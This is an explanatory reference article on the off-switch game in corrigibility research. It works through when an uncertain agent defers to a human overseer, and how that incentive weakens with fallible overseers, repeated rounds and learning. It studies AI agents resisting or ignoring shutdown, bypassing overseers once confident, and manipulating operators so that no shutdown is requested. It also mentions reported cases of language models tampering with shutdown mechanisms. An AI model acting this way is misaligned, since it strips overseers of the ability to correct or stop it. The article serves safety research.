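# Does the off-switch result survive repeated decisions, learning and several overseers?

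## What does the one-shot result say, and what does it assume?

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that can either let a human switch it off or prevent her from doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to study when an artificial agent has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The main result concerns an agent that tries to bring about what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. If the human judges well, the agent expects to do at least as well by proposing its action and letting her stop it as by acting without her permission or shutting itself off. If it also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, it expects to do strictly better by proposing.

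The off-switch result comes from research on corrigibility, the willingness of an artificial agent to let people correct it or switch it off. It covers one decision by one agent under one human, and much of the later research is about what happens to the result when those conditions change. Papers on the off-switch game call the machine a robot (R) or an assistant (A); the general word is agent. The overseer is the human who can approve an action or press the switch. An agent defers when it proposes an action and leaves the decision to the overseer. It bypasses her when it acts without giving her a chance to intervene.

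### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The standard argument that this won't always work starts with an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected score on an objective fixed in advance, which need not mention survival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a line from Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If somebody switches off a coffee-fetching robot in the corridor, no coffee arrives, so a plan that includes blocking the switch has a slightly better chance of success than the same plan without it. In 2008 Steve Omohundro described self-preservation as a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal.

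Nate Soares and colleagues tried an obvious fix in their 2015 paper setting out the shutdown problem. They rewrote the objective so that shutdown would not leave the agent worse off, but at best the resulting agent was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

But the argument from fixed goals has a gap. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that what serves one goal can be bad for the whole set. We can't draw a conclusion about shutdown without some claim about what the goals are and how much each weighs. Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley (2024), which states that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the shutdown button unpressed will reliably act to prevent it from being pressed. Thorstad replies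 that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about the person asking will treat it as evidence. Thorstad cites the off-switch game as a standard version of this idea.

The game requires more of the agent than the dog's obedience. The agent moves first, and has to decide whether to leave the switch working before it knows whether anyone will press it.

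### The moves, the payoffs and Δ

The agent has an action *a* in mind. Its worth to the overseer is a number U, on a scale where shutdown counts as zero. She knows U, but she cannot write her preferences down in a form the agent could simply read off. The agent has only a belief about U, that is, a probability for each value it might take. It moves first and has three options. It can bypass her and do *a*; it can shut itself off, a move written *s*; or it can defer, written *w(a)*, which means that it announces *a* and waits. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. Agent and overseer receive the same payoff:

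| The agent's move | She presses the switch | She lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| defers, *w(a)* | 0 | U |
| bypasses her, *a* | U | U |
| shuts itself off, *s* | 0 | 0 |

Only in the top row does her choice make any difference.

Suppose that *a* is worth +10 with probability p = 0.6 and −10 otherwise. This example recurs throughout. The example and all calculations with it are this reference's own, not published results. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and shutting off has a value of 0, so an agent with only those two options would act, and would do harm four times in ten.

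To compare deferring with the alternatives, let π(U) be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the expected value under the agent's belief. Taking the maximum inside gives an equivalent form:

Δ = min{ E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] }

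Deferring is the agent's best option only if it beats both bypassing the human and shutting itself off. Its gain over bypassing is E[−U·(1 − π(U))], which is positive if the actions she stops by pressing the switch are bad on balance. Its gain over shutting off is E[U·π(U)], which is positive if the actions she allows are good on balance.

Now suppose that she allows the action with a fixed probability q < 1, regardless of U. Deferring is then worth q·E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. In the example, where E[U] = 2, deferring is worth 2q, so the agent does better to disable the switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the crucial feature of the model is that the agent has an incentive to keep the switch only because her pressing it is linked to the action being bad.

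### Theorem 1: a rational overseer

The overseer is rational if she allows the action exactly when U ≥ 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational overseer, Δ ≥ 0 whatever the agent believes about U, and Δ > 0 whenever the agent gives positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

The proof takes two lines. With a rational overseer π(U) is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, so the two quantities inside the minimum become

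E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0) and E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0).

One quantity is the average size of the loss she prevents, times the chance of a loss. The other is the average size of the gain she lets through, times the chance of a gain. Neither quantity can be negative, so their minimum can't be either, and if U could be either positive or negative, both are above zero. The agent reasons that the action was good if she lets it go ahead and bad if she stops it, so it accepts either decision.

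In the running example, a perfect overseer allows the action in the six cases out of ten where it is worth 10 and stops it in the rest. Deferring is therefore worth 6 on average and acting is worth 2, so Δ = 6 − 2 = 4.

An assistant has less incentive to ask first when it is more confident that the person wants the action, but it still has some. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example adapted from Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent sure she would like the hotel, and the theorem still holds, but asking is better by only half a unit, at 40.5 against 40.

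An agent that knows U exactly gains nothing by deferring to a rational overseer and loses by deferring to one who is not fully rational, who can only turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore say the incentive to defer comes from both the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants and the assumption that she is good at choosing accordingly.

### The comparison with the value of information

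The authors call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem of decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967, which Skyrms restates in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let k range over the possible results of an experiment and j over the available acts, and let g(k, j) be the expected contribution of act j in the cases where result k comes up. Someone who decides before the experiment must choose one act for all results and gets max_j Σ_k g(k, j). Someone who decides afterwards can pick the best act for each result and gets Σ_k max_j g(k, j). The second sum is never smaller, and it is larger if no single act is best for every result.

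Theorem 1 follows if a rational overseer replaces the experiment. Deferring to her is worth E[max{U, 0}], because she takes the better option in every case, whereas deciding without her is worth max{E[U], 0}, the value of the option that is better on average.

Skyrms lists several conditions that the proof of Good's theorem leaves unstated. The experiment must not alter the situation it is meant to reveal, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The decision-maker must also be certain of updating correctly on the result and then choosing the best act. Neth argues that real agents will often lack this certainty. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly can, in some situations, rationally refuse free information. An agent that puts extra weight on the worst case can too, and people who dislike risk might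 well ask for such an agent.

A more serious weakness in the analogy is that a person who has paid for an experiment is free to ignore the result, whereas an agent that has deferred to the overseer must accept her decision. This difference doesn't matter as long as she is never wrong.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Let the overseer in the running example err with probability ε in either direction, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is now worth

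10·p·(1 − ε) − 10·(1 − p)·ε = 10(p − ε),

against 10(2p − 1) for acting and 0 for shutting off. Deferring beats acting when p < 1 − ε and beats shutting off when p > ε. The agent therefore strictly prefers to defer only while

ε < p < 1 − ε.

With p = 0.6 and an overseer who is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 5 and Δ is 3. The agent has an incentive to defer until the overseer's error rate reaches 0.4. With p = 0.95 and the same overseer, acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so the agent bypasses her.

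The agent defers exactly when it would follow her verdict if it could hear it and then choose freely. After a "no", the probability that the action is good falls from p to pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)), which is below one half exactly when p < 1 − ε. After a "yes", the probability is above one half exactly when p > ε. At p = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, her "no" lowers the probability only to about 0.68, so an agent free to choose would still go ahead.

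Neth finds the same failure in the hotel case. When the booking's value is spread between −10 and 90, Rob stops deferring to Alice once her chance of giving a misleading answer passes about 1.2 percent. At 2 percent, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer while keeping the right to disregard it is worth 40, the same as booking without asking, because Rob would book whatever she said. Every condition of Good's theorem holds in this case. Deferring is worth less because it binds Rob to Alice's answer.

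An agent arguably should not obey a person who is probably mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which it would be irresponsible to fit with a big red button for the child. Neth grants that bypassing the human can be rational, and reasonable to an onlooker too, provided the agent's starting probabilities are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers did not need to get the objective exactly right, since the human could always step in. Once she can err, whether she gets to step in depends on the agent's starting probabilities, and there is little reason to think those are easier to specify than the objective was. The optimistic reading seems to me hardest to defend here, because the guarantee is weakest for a confident agent, and people would most want to stop a confident agent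 whose starting probabilities are bad.

Real overseers do not err at one flat rate, and most people get large matters right more often than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an overseer who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how noisy her judgement is. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit she tosses a coin. By this formula she wrongly stops an action worth β about 27 percent of the time, and one worth 3β just under 5 percent of the time. The authors also assume that the agent's belief about U is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here μ is the agent's best estimate of the action's worth and σ² (the variance) measures its uncertainty. Their Theorem 2 then states:

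Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

π′(U) is the slope of her approval curve, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its worth rises. C is the event that she overrules what the agent would have done alone, and |μ|·Pr(C) is what her interventions would cost if they were as random as lightning. Against that cost stands the agent's uncertainty multiplied by her average responsiveness to what is at stake. If she is on average no more likely to allow better actions than worse ones, deferring cannot have a positive incentive.

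The derivation uses the identity E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)], which holds when U is Gaussian. The agent's best alternative is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this value reduces the μ terms to −|μ| times the probability that the overseer overrules the agent.

Theorem 2 leaves the boundary between deferring and not deferring inside two expectations, and the original authors plotted it numerically. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a closed form on the way to a study of several agents. For a Gaussian belief and the noisy overseer above, deferring is at least as good as either alternative exactly when

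|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

with Δ = 0 only at equality. The agent defers if its estimate is close enough to zero, where "close enough" widens with its uncertainty and narrows with her noise. Their proof takes μ ≥ 0, so that the alternative is to act, and writes Δ as −E[U / (e^(U/β) + 1)]. A factor e^(−U/(2β)) comes out of the fraction. Multiplying a bell curve by that factor slides its centre down by σ²/(2β) and rescales it, and the function that is left is positive for positive U and equally negative for negative U. Its average therefore has the sign of the new centre, μ − σ²/(2β), and Δ has the opposite sign. Symmetry covers negative μ.

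The threshold agrees well with the simpler rule. The running example has mean 2 and variance 96. An agent whose belief is Gaussian with the same mean and variance defers up to β = 24. At that noise level, the overseer gets a decision worth ±10 wrong about 40 percent of the time, almost exactly the limit of 0.4 found above.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer could make the agent more corrigible by making it less certain about U, using a version of the game where the agent receives a noisy hint about U. Inflating the agent's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. The loss from inflating it was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

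### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to drop the assumptions of bell curves and logistic errors, which are more convenient than realistic. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who, with some probability, has the reverse of her true preferences. The agent's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is at least zero, the action's average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The value of deferring is the gain from good actions she rightly allows minus the loss from bad ones she wrongly allows. With symmetric errors, this again gives 10(p − ε) in the running example.

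However, their claim to cover arbitrary patterns of error is too strong. The formula multiplies the overseer's rate of correct decisions by the average worth of all good actions, which is correct only if her errors do not depend on how much is at stake. If a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the overseer stops it exactly when it is worth 1, the formula gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, but the true value is 0.5 × 19 = 9.5. The noisy overseer of Theorem 2 errs mostly when little is at stake, so calculating from the five numbers underestimates the value of deferring to her.

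Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, raise a different objection to that model, that making mistakes is not the same as trying to make things worse. They also add a step the earlier papers lacked. The human first sends the agent a set of comparisons between options, and the agent learns her utility from these before it decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. As in the earlier papers, an uncertain agent always does best to defer to a rational human, and an agent with no uncertainty never does best to defer to a fallible one. When the human is fallible and the agent is uncertain, the best choice depends on the model's parameter values. In 1,000 simulated runs with 30 noisy comparisons each, agents that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes deferred, while an agent that kept only its single best estimate of her utility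 never did.

### What the theorems take for granted

Theorem 1 puts almost no restriction on what the agent believes about U. Its restrictions lie in the set-up:

- There is one round. Shutdown costs the agent this one action and no later ones, so the value of staying on for future decisions never enters the comparison.
- Asking is free. With a perfect overseer Δ in the running example is 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the agent would pay up to 4 to ask at p = 0.6 but only 0.5 at p = 0.95. Benavoli and colleagues show that once messages have a cost, an agent certain of the human's utility never defers, even if she is rational.
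- Agent and overseer share a payoff. An agent with some other objective learns from her verdict what she wants, and has no reason to act on it.
- The overseer knows what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side has private information, giving her more of it can even make the agent defer less.
- Her decision is the only evidence about U that the agent can get.
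- The agent's model of her is correct. Δ is an expected value by the agent's own lights, and an agent that wrongly puts her error rate at one half will bypass a perfect overseer in the running example, and collect 2 where it could have had 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They left adding a second human, and making the human uncertain about the agent's plans, to future work, and closed by naming sequential decisions and misspecified models as the next things to study. They also called the lack of other evidence about U an important limitation. They noted that an agent with another way to learn about U might have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather that information, and only then decide whether to act.

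## What changes when there is more than one decision?

In the one-round game, an agent that shuts down gives up one action. With a hundred rounds left, it also gives up everything it might have done in the later ones. The expected payoff of all later rounds, if the agent stays on, is its continuation value, V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave shutdown a payoff of zero, which is harmless in a single round, but when more rounds follow, V can be large enough that the agent does better to bypass even an overseer who never misjudges an action.

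### What shutdown costs

Suppose that the overseer can reject an action only by switching the agent off for good. She is always right about the action in front of her, and she presses exactly when its worth U is below zero. Suppose also that V is the same whatever the present action is worth. If the agent bypasses her, it expects E[U] + V. If it defers, it gets U + V when she lets it proceed and nothing when she presses. Deferring therefore beats bypassing by

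Pr(press) × (L − V),

where L is the average loss from the actions she would stop. In the running example, where the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, the difference is 0.4 × (10 − V). With V = 0 it equals 4, the one-round result. Once V passes 10, the agent prefers to bypass her.

It doesn't take many rounds to get there. Let every round bring a new action with the same odds, independent of the others, and let the agent bypass the overseer for one round at a time. Working backwards from the last round gives these values:

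| Rounds left | V | Deferring, 0.6 × (10 + V) | Bypassing, 2 + V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 11.76 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 11.76 | 13.06 | 13.76 |

The agent defers in the last three rounds and bypasses her in every earlier round. If a single bypass disabled the switch permanently, the agent would lose her help in all later rounds, and it would take eight rounds rather than four to make bypassing worthwhile.

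Continuation value also explains why ordinary reinforcement learners, systems that learn to collect as much reward as possible, can have a reason to interfere with a switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one where an interruption can hold the agent in place until the episode ends, while it loses a point at every step. The agent gets its highest reward by stepping on a button that disables the interruption. If shutdown brings a return of zero, an agent has a reason to avoid it when it expects positive future reward and to seek it when it expects negative future reward.

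Under Elliott Thornley's theorem, which Thorstad sets out in detail, an agent will also reliably prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, depending on whether it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed or pressed. For an agent that maximises expected value, lowering the chance of a press from g to f is worth (g − f) × V, provided that a press gives no information about the value of later rounds.

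In the off-switch game a press is supposed to reveal something. An agent that shares the overseer's payoff should therefore ask what carrying on is worth in the cases where she would press, and the average over all cases can mislead it. Blocking the switch gains it

Pr(press) × E[value of carrying on | press].

If she presses the switch only when continuing would do harm, this quantity is negative no matter how large V is on average. The agent in the table bypasses her because she instead presses when a single action is bad, which also cancels later rounds that have nothing wrong with them.

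### Leaving the switch alone, obeying it, and dropping the action

In the one-round game, an agent that defers leaves the switch intact, shuts down if the overseer presses it, and drops the rejected action, all in a single move. Over several rounds, it can do some of these things without the others. It can leave the switch intact but ignore an order to shut down, or drop a rejected action but keep running and propose another. It can also obey every order after using earlier rounds to ensure that it receives few.

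*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates these behaviours by dividing the interaction into four events: an early decision by the agent, the human's request, the agent's later decision whether to obey, and the shutdown itself. The paper's example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person never wants to leave, or it could open a new chat window after being asked to stop. The model treats the decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events because an agent that has created other agents may be willing to stop but unable to stop everything it started. The separation also covers cases where a human pulls the plug, whether or not the agent is willing to stop.

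Thorstad similarly distinguishes between shutting down when asked and not trying to prevent the request. He drops Thornley's further requirement that the agent not try to cause a request, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it.

The distinction also matters for testing. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert shutdown requests into recorded sessions of language-model agents and check whether the models stop. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score.

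Carey and Everitt study a single request because they see a one-step interaction as a snapshot of a longer one. At any moment, everything the agent has done so far counts as its early decision, and the question is whether it stops now. This is a reasonable way to describe obedience, but it leaves open what the human must know about the agent's future to make the right request.

### A hundred rounds and a missing reply

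Three changes turn the off-switch game into a repeated one. First, the agent can do nothing for a round without shutting down. In a one-round game the two are equivalent, but over several rounds an agent that does nothing can still act later. Second, the order to shut down is a message, so the agent chooses whether to comply. Third, the agent can propose conditional plans, which specify what it will do after each possible reply. Under a four-round plan, for example, the agent might ask for the human's opinion in rounds one and three, shut down if she says so, otherwise act, and switch itself off at the end.

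A conditional plan can replace the single action of the original game. The agent proposes the plan, the overseer approves or rejects it, and the payoff is whatever the plan yields over its whole course. So a repeated game always has an equivalent one-round form, and repetition alone does not refute Theorem 1, the result that deferring to a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives. Whether the theorem still gives the agent a reason to obey depends on what it can infer from the overseer's replies.

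Suppose a game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, *a*, worth −1 each time the agent performs it, and *b*, worth +1. The human knows both values and the agent knows neither. In the first round the agent proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that *a* is not worth doing. If there were only one round and the agent had nothing else to gain, it would stop there. But 99 rounds remain and it has learned nothing about *b*, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes *b* in the next.

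If the agent gives *b* an even chance of being worth +1 or −1, staying on has an expected value of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, against 0 for obeying. Staying on would still be better if *b* had only a one percent chance of being good. Asking carries no penalty and the human can reject *b* too, so the agent risks no loss by staying on. With a longer list of actions, it could propose them one by one, ignoring a shutdown order after each rejection.

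The agent leaves the switch intact and drops the action she rejected, but it disobeys her order to shut down. By her own standards she is better off, with 99 instead of 0. She wanted to reject *a* and keep the agent running, but she had only two possible replies, and the closest was an order to shut down.

Giving her a third reply, "wait", fixes this. It means that the agent should not take the proposed action but should stay on. She can then answer "wait" to *a* if *b* is worth doing, and order a shutdown only if no option is. An agent that receives the order can infer that its other options are not worth doing either, so it has no reason to stay on.

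The third reply also removes the problem in the table above. When a perfect overseer can reject an action without ending the run, deferring to her is worth E[max{U, 0}] + V, bypassing her is worth E[U] + V, and doing nothing for the round is worth V. V appears in all three, so it cancels and leaves the one-round comparison. In the running example Δ, the incentive to defer, is 4 however many rounds are left. Four rounds are worth 24, compared with 13.76 when every rejection is a shutdown. But if acting now changes what the agent can do in later rounds, V depends on the action and no longer cancels.

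### What a press says about the future

A two-round case shows how much depends on why the overseer presses the off switch. The agent has proposed a first action, and the overseer has ordered it to shut down. The agent has a second action in mind, with the same odds as in the running example, and the overseer knows what that action is worth. The agent can obey, or it can stay on and propose the second action.

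| She orders a shutdown when | Chance that the second action is good, after the order | Obeying | Staying on and proposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the present action is bad | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| nothing the agent could still do is worth more than stopping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she judges only the present action, her order is no evidence about the next action. Staying on is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will allow the second action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If she judges the whole future, her order rules out a good second action, and the agent gains nothing by staying on.

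In the second row, however, the agent is indifferent between obeying and staying on, so the strict preference in the original theorem no longer holds. This is because the overseer can use "wait" to reject a bad action without switching the agent off. If she can do this for every bad action, forever, without error and without losing anything by it, she never needs to switch the agent off. A shutdown order becomes strictly better for both of them if leaving the agent on uses up something of value, such as electricity or her attention, or if she suspects that it will one day act without asking.

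Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever she expects a better result from shutdown than from letting the agent proceed. She must base this expectation on the agent's actual policy, past and future, and on the information she has. The definition allows her to request shutdown more often than she needs to, so even a human who always requests it is vigilant. The more she knows about the agent's future policy, the fewer unnecessary requests she has to make.

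Vigilance protects the human if the agent is also obedient and cautious. An obedient agent shuts down whenever she requests it. A cautious agent is one whose shutdown would, on average, leave her no worse off than a neutral outcome. Without caution, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human need not stop an agent whose absence would be a disaster. Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions together give a non-negative expected payoff. When letting the agent proceed would be worse than stopping it, she asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, letting it proceed is at least as good as stopping it. The average result is therefore at least as good as shutdown, which has an average value of zero or more because the agent is cautious.

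The proof assumes that the agent obeys, without showing that it has a reason to. The overseer's safety depends on her pressing the off switch whenever the future is bad, but the agent's incentive to obey depends on her pressing it *only* when the future is bad. If she switches the agent off at the slightest doubt, she is being vigilant, but an agent that knows her habits has little reason to think that any particular press is right.

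According to Biyani and colleagues, experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) showed some language models tampering with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The theorem is about agents that maximise a human's payoff while unsure what that payoff is. Nobody has established that these models are such agents, so the experiments do not test the theorem.

### When the one-round theorem carries over

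The theorem still holds for repeated decisions under five conditions: the agent and overseer share a payoff, asking is free, the overseer knows everything the agent knows, she can judge whole plans, and she has a reply for every choice she might want to make. The argument below is this reference's own extension of the reasoning behind Good's theorem on free information, not a published result.

Let a plan π specify what the agent does in every remaining round, given anything it may observe or hear by then. Shutting down at once is one such plan. Let G(π) be the total payoff that the overseer expects from π, given all she knows. When the agent defers, she picks the plan with the highest G. When it decides alone, it has to settle on one plan without knowing what she knows. Its expected payoffs from deferring and from deciding alone satisfy

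E[max_π G(π)] ≥ max_π E[G(π)],

where E averages over what she might know. The left side is larger unless some single plan is sure to be at least as good as all the others. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the decision to her.

A further step shows that the agent has no reason to disobey. Any plan π* she picks, including "shut down", has the highest G given what she knows at that moment. Once the agent hears her choice, it can rule out every case in which another plan would have been better, so it also ranks π* first or equal first. The two steps need separate proofs because, as the hundred-round game showed, an agent can prefer to ask and still ignore the answer.

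If the payoff is not shared but the other conditions hold, she picks the plan that is best by her standards, and it does not follow that the plan is good by the agent's. If instead only asking reduces the payoff, that loss is subtracted from the left side of the inequality, which may then fail.

The argument depends on what the overseer knows when it replaces the agent's own estimate of a plan with E[G(π)]. If she knows everything the agent knows and they agree about the odds, the average of her possible estimates equals the agent's estimate. But if the agent has checked and found that its action is worth +10, while she lacks that evidence and thinks the action is probably bad, she will stop it. The agent then expects 0 from deferring and 10 from bypassing her. This problem doesn't arise when she knows something the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent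 that knew her preferences exactly could choose a course she knows to be disastrous if it lacked some key fact, so the switch would still be useful.

If the overseer can't judge whole plans, she maximises something other than G. For example, an overseer who looks only at the present action makes no mistakes about that action, but the agent cannot infer from her order that the rest of its plan is bad.

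Giving the overseer too few replies can lead to a worse outcome even when her judgement is perfect. Suppose the first action is worth −20 and the second is worth either +10 or −10, with the usual odds, and she can only let the agent carry out both or switch it off. Carrying out both is worth −10 or −30, so she is right to switch it off every time. The agent therefore learns nothing about the second action from her choice. She would have liked it best if the agent dropped the first action and carried out the second if it was good, but she had no reply for that. An agent that drops the first action and proposes the second to her expects 6. One extra reply, "wait", is enough here because only one other plan was worth choosing. If the agent could do the same job in many ways, it would need an overseer who can say which way she wants, or enough rounds of questions, asked without penalty, to find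 out.

### Judging long plans

Of the five conditions, the ability to judge whole plans is perhaps the hardest for a person to meet. A plan that allows for three possible replies in each of ten rounds has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of replies, and what the agent does after each of them may matter. People make mistakes about much simpler things, and the agent will know this if its model of the overseer is accurate. If she wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, a rejection no longer proves that a plan is bad, and her error rate probably grows with the length and complexity of the plan.

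Errors have a worse effect in the repeated game than in the single round. Return to the two-round case, and let the overseer judge the future with an error rate of 0.1 in either direction. Before her order the second action had a 0.6 chance of being good. After it, the chance is

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

In one round the agent would accept this verdict. But if it can stay on and ask about the same action again, and her second error is independent of her first, the second question is worth 10 × (0.14 − 0.1), or about 0.4, which is more than the 0 it gets by obeying. A "no" and a later "yes" from an equally reliable source cancel out, returning the agent to its original odds. So it prefers asking again to shutting down whenever it originally thought the action more likely good than bad. With a perfect overseer it was indifferent between the two, but with any error rate above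 zero and below one half it prefers to stay on. If she would repeat her mistake, however, asking again is worth nothing.

An agent that wrongly believed its overseer was perfect would still obey her, but it would trust her approvals just as much. If she approved a plan with a subtle harmful consequence, the agent would carry it out and conclude that she wanted the consequence.

One proposal is to avoid asking her to evaluate long plans. She approves only plans in which the agent asks before each action, does what she says, and shuts down if she tells it to. She can check that a plan has this form without working out where it leads. She then judges one small action at a time, and if the actions are simple enough, it is more plausible that she judges them correctly. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which matters when her attention is limited.

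Smaller steps also give her more chances to be wrong. If she judges each step correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, she gets all of 100 steps right only about 37 percent of the time. To do as well as someone who judges the whole plan correctly nine times in ten, she needs an error rate of about one in a thousand per step. Blocking a good step by mistake does little damage if the agent can come back to it later, but a harmful step that she allows may be impossible to undo.

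The main objection to the proposal is that small steps can be just as opaque as long plans. Whoever writes down the model chooses what counts as a single action. It could be making paperclips, building and running a paperclip factory, bending one piece of wire, or sending one bit to a robot arm. People find it natural to have an opinion about "make paperclips", but few could say whether a particular bit should go to the arm, even though that is a far smaller step. Nobody has a general method for finding the size of action at which human judgement works best.

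Splitting a plan also brings back the overseer who looks only at the present action. This does no harm when the steps are independent, because the best plan then consists of the steps that are good by themselves. In most long tasks, though, the steps depend on each other. She will reject a step that loses 1 but makes possible a later gain of 10, and allow a step that gains 1 but commits the agent to a later loss of 10. To judge either step correctly, she needs the same forecast of the agent's future behaviour that made the long plan hard to judge.

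## Does the reason to defer fade as the agent learns?

An agent that repeatedly asks its overseer about the same kind of action learns something about what she wants from each answer. In the one-round game, a confident agent had no reason to defer to an overseer who makes mistakes. Neth adds that this can happen even when the overseer is a good judge. For any error rate above zero, an agent can be confident enough to go ahead without asking, and it can become that confident through ordinary learning.

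*Problem of fully updated deference*, an explanatory article on the website Arbital, argues that an agent has no reason to defer once it has learned what people know about its goal. Until then, people might hope to persuade it to accept shutdown because they know something about the goal that it doesn't, but the agent would do better still to watch them until it has learned this. The published off-switch theorems don't establish how soon this happens. Benavoli and colleagues leave the repeated game to future work, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* assumes a single round with free feedback. The calculations below are therefore this reference's own unless a source is named.

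### Updating on her answers

In the running example, an action is worth +10 with probability p = 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The agent now faces this action in every round, and its worth never changes. The overseer errs with probability ε = 0.2 in either direction, independently each time, and her "no" vetoes the action for that round only. Acting without asking doesn't reveal the action's worth, so the agent learns only from her answers.

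An approval is four times as likely for a good action as for a bad one (0.8 against 0.2). It therefore multiplies the odds that the action is good by four, and a refusal divides them by four. An agent that looks one round ahead then compares its options as follows:

| Answers so far | p | Asking | Acting | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.600 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 | ask |
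| one approval | 0.857 | 6.57 | 7.14 | 0 | act |
| one refusal | 0.273 | 0.73 | −4.55 | 0 | ask |
| two refusals | 0.086 | −1.14 | −8.29 | 0 | drop the action |

A single approval lifts p above 1 − ε = 0.8, and the agent stops asking. A refusal followed by an approval returns p to 0.6. On average, the agent asks 1.7 questions before it either acts alone in every later round or gives up the action.

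An agent at p = 0.857 is still far from fully updated. There is a one in seven chance that the action is bad, and an agent that has stopped asking never finds out. If the action is bad, there is about a 24 percent chance that the agent ends up performing it in every later round.

### Looking further ahead

The agent in the table ignores the fact that an answer now can improve its later choices. We can measure the effect by comparing this agent with one that knows what the action is worth. Asking yields 10ε = 2 less on average than the informed agent gets, whatever the value of p, because one time in five the overseer either blocks a gain of 10 or allows a loss of 10. Acting without asking yields 10(1 − p) less on average, which is the chance that the action is bad times the loss. At p = 0.857 that is 1.43, so acting is better for one round. But an agent that has stopped asking gets 1.43 less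 on average in every remaining round.

With two rounds left at p = 0.857, the two considerations balance exactly. Acting twice is worth 2 × 7.14 = 14.29. Asking now is worth 6.57 in the present round. She then approves with probability 5/7, which raises p to 0.96 and makes acting in the last round worth 9.2. With probability 2/7 she refuses, p falls to 0.6, and the agent asks again for an expected 4. The total is

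6.57 + (5/7) × 9.2 + (2/7) × 4 = 14.29.

With three rounds left, asking is worth 22.09, while acting in every round is worth 21.43. An answer is worth more when more rounds remain, so an agent that plans ahead keeps asking after a short-sighted one has stopped.

It still stops eventually if it discounts later rounds. Let each round count γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. Even if the agent could learn the truth after this round, it would save at most 10(1 − p) in each later round, and all the later rounds together carry a weight of γ/(1 − γ). Asking instead of acting costs an extra 10ε − 10(1 − p) now. The extra cost exceeds the largest possible saving once

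1 − p < ε(1 − γ).

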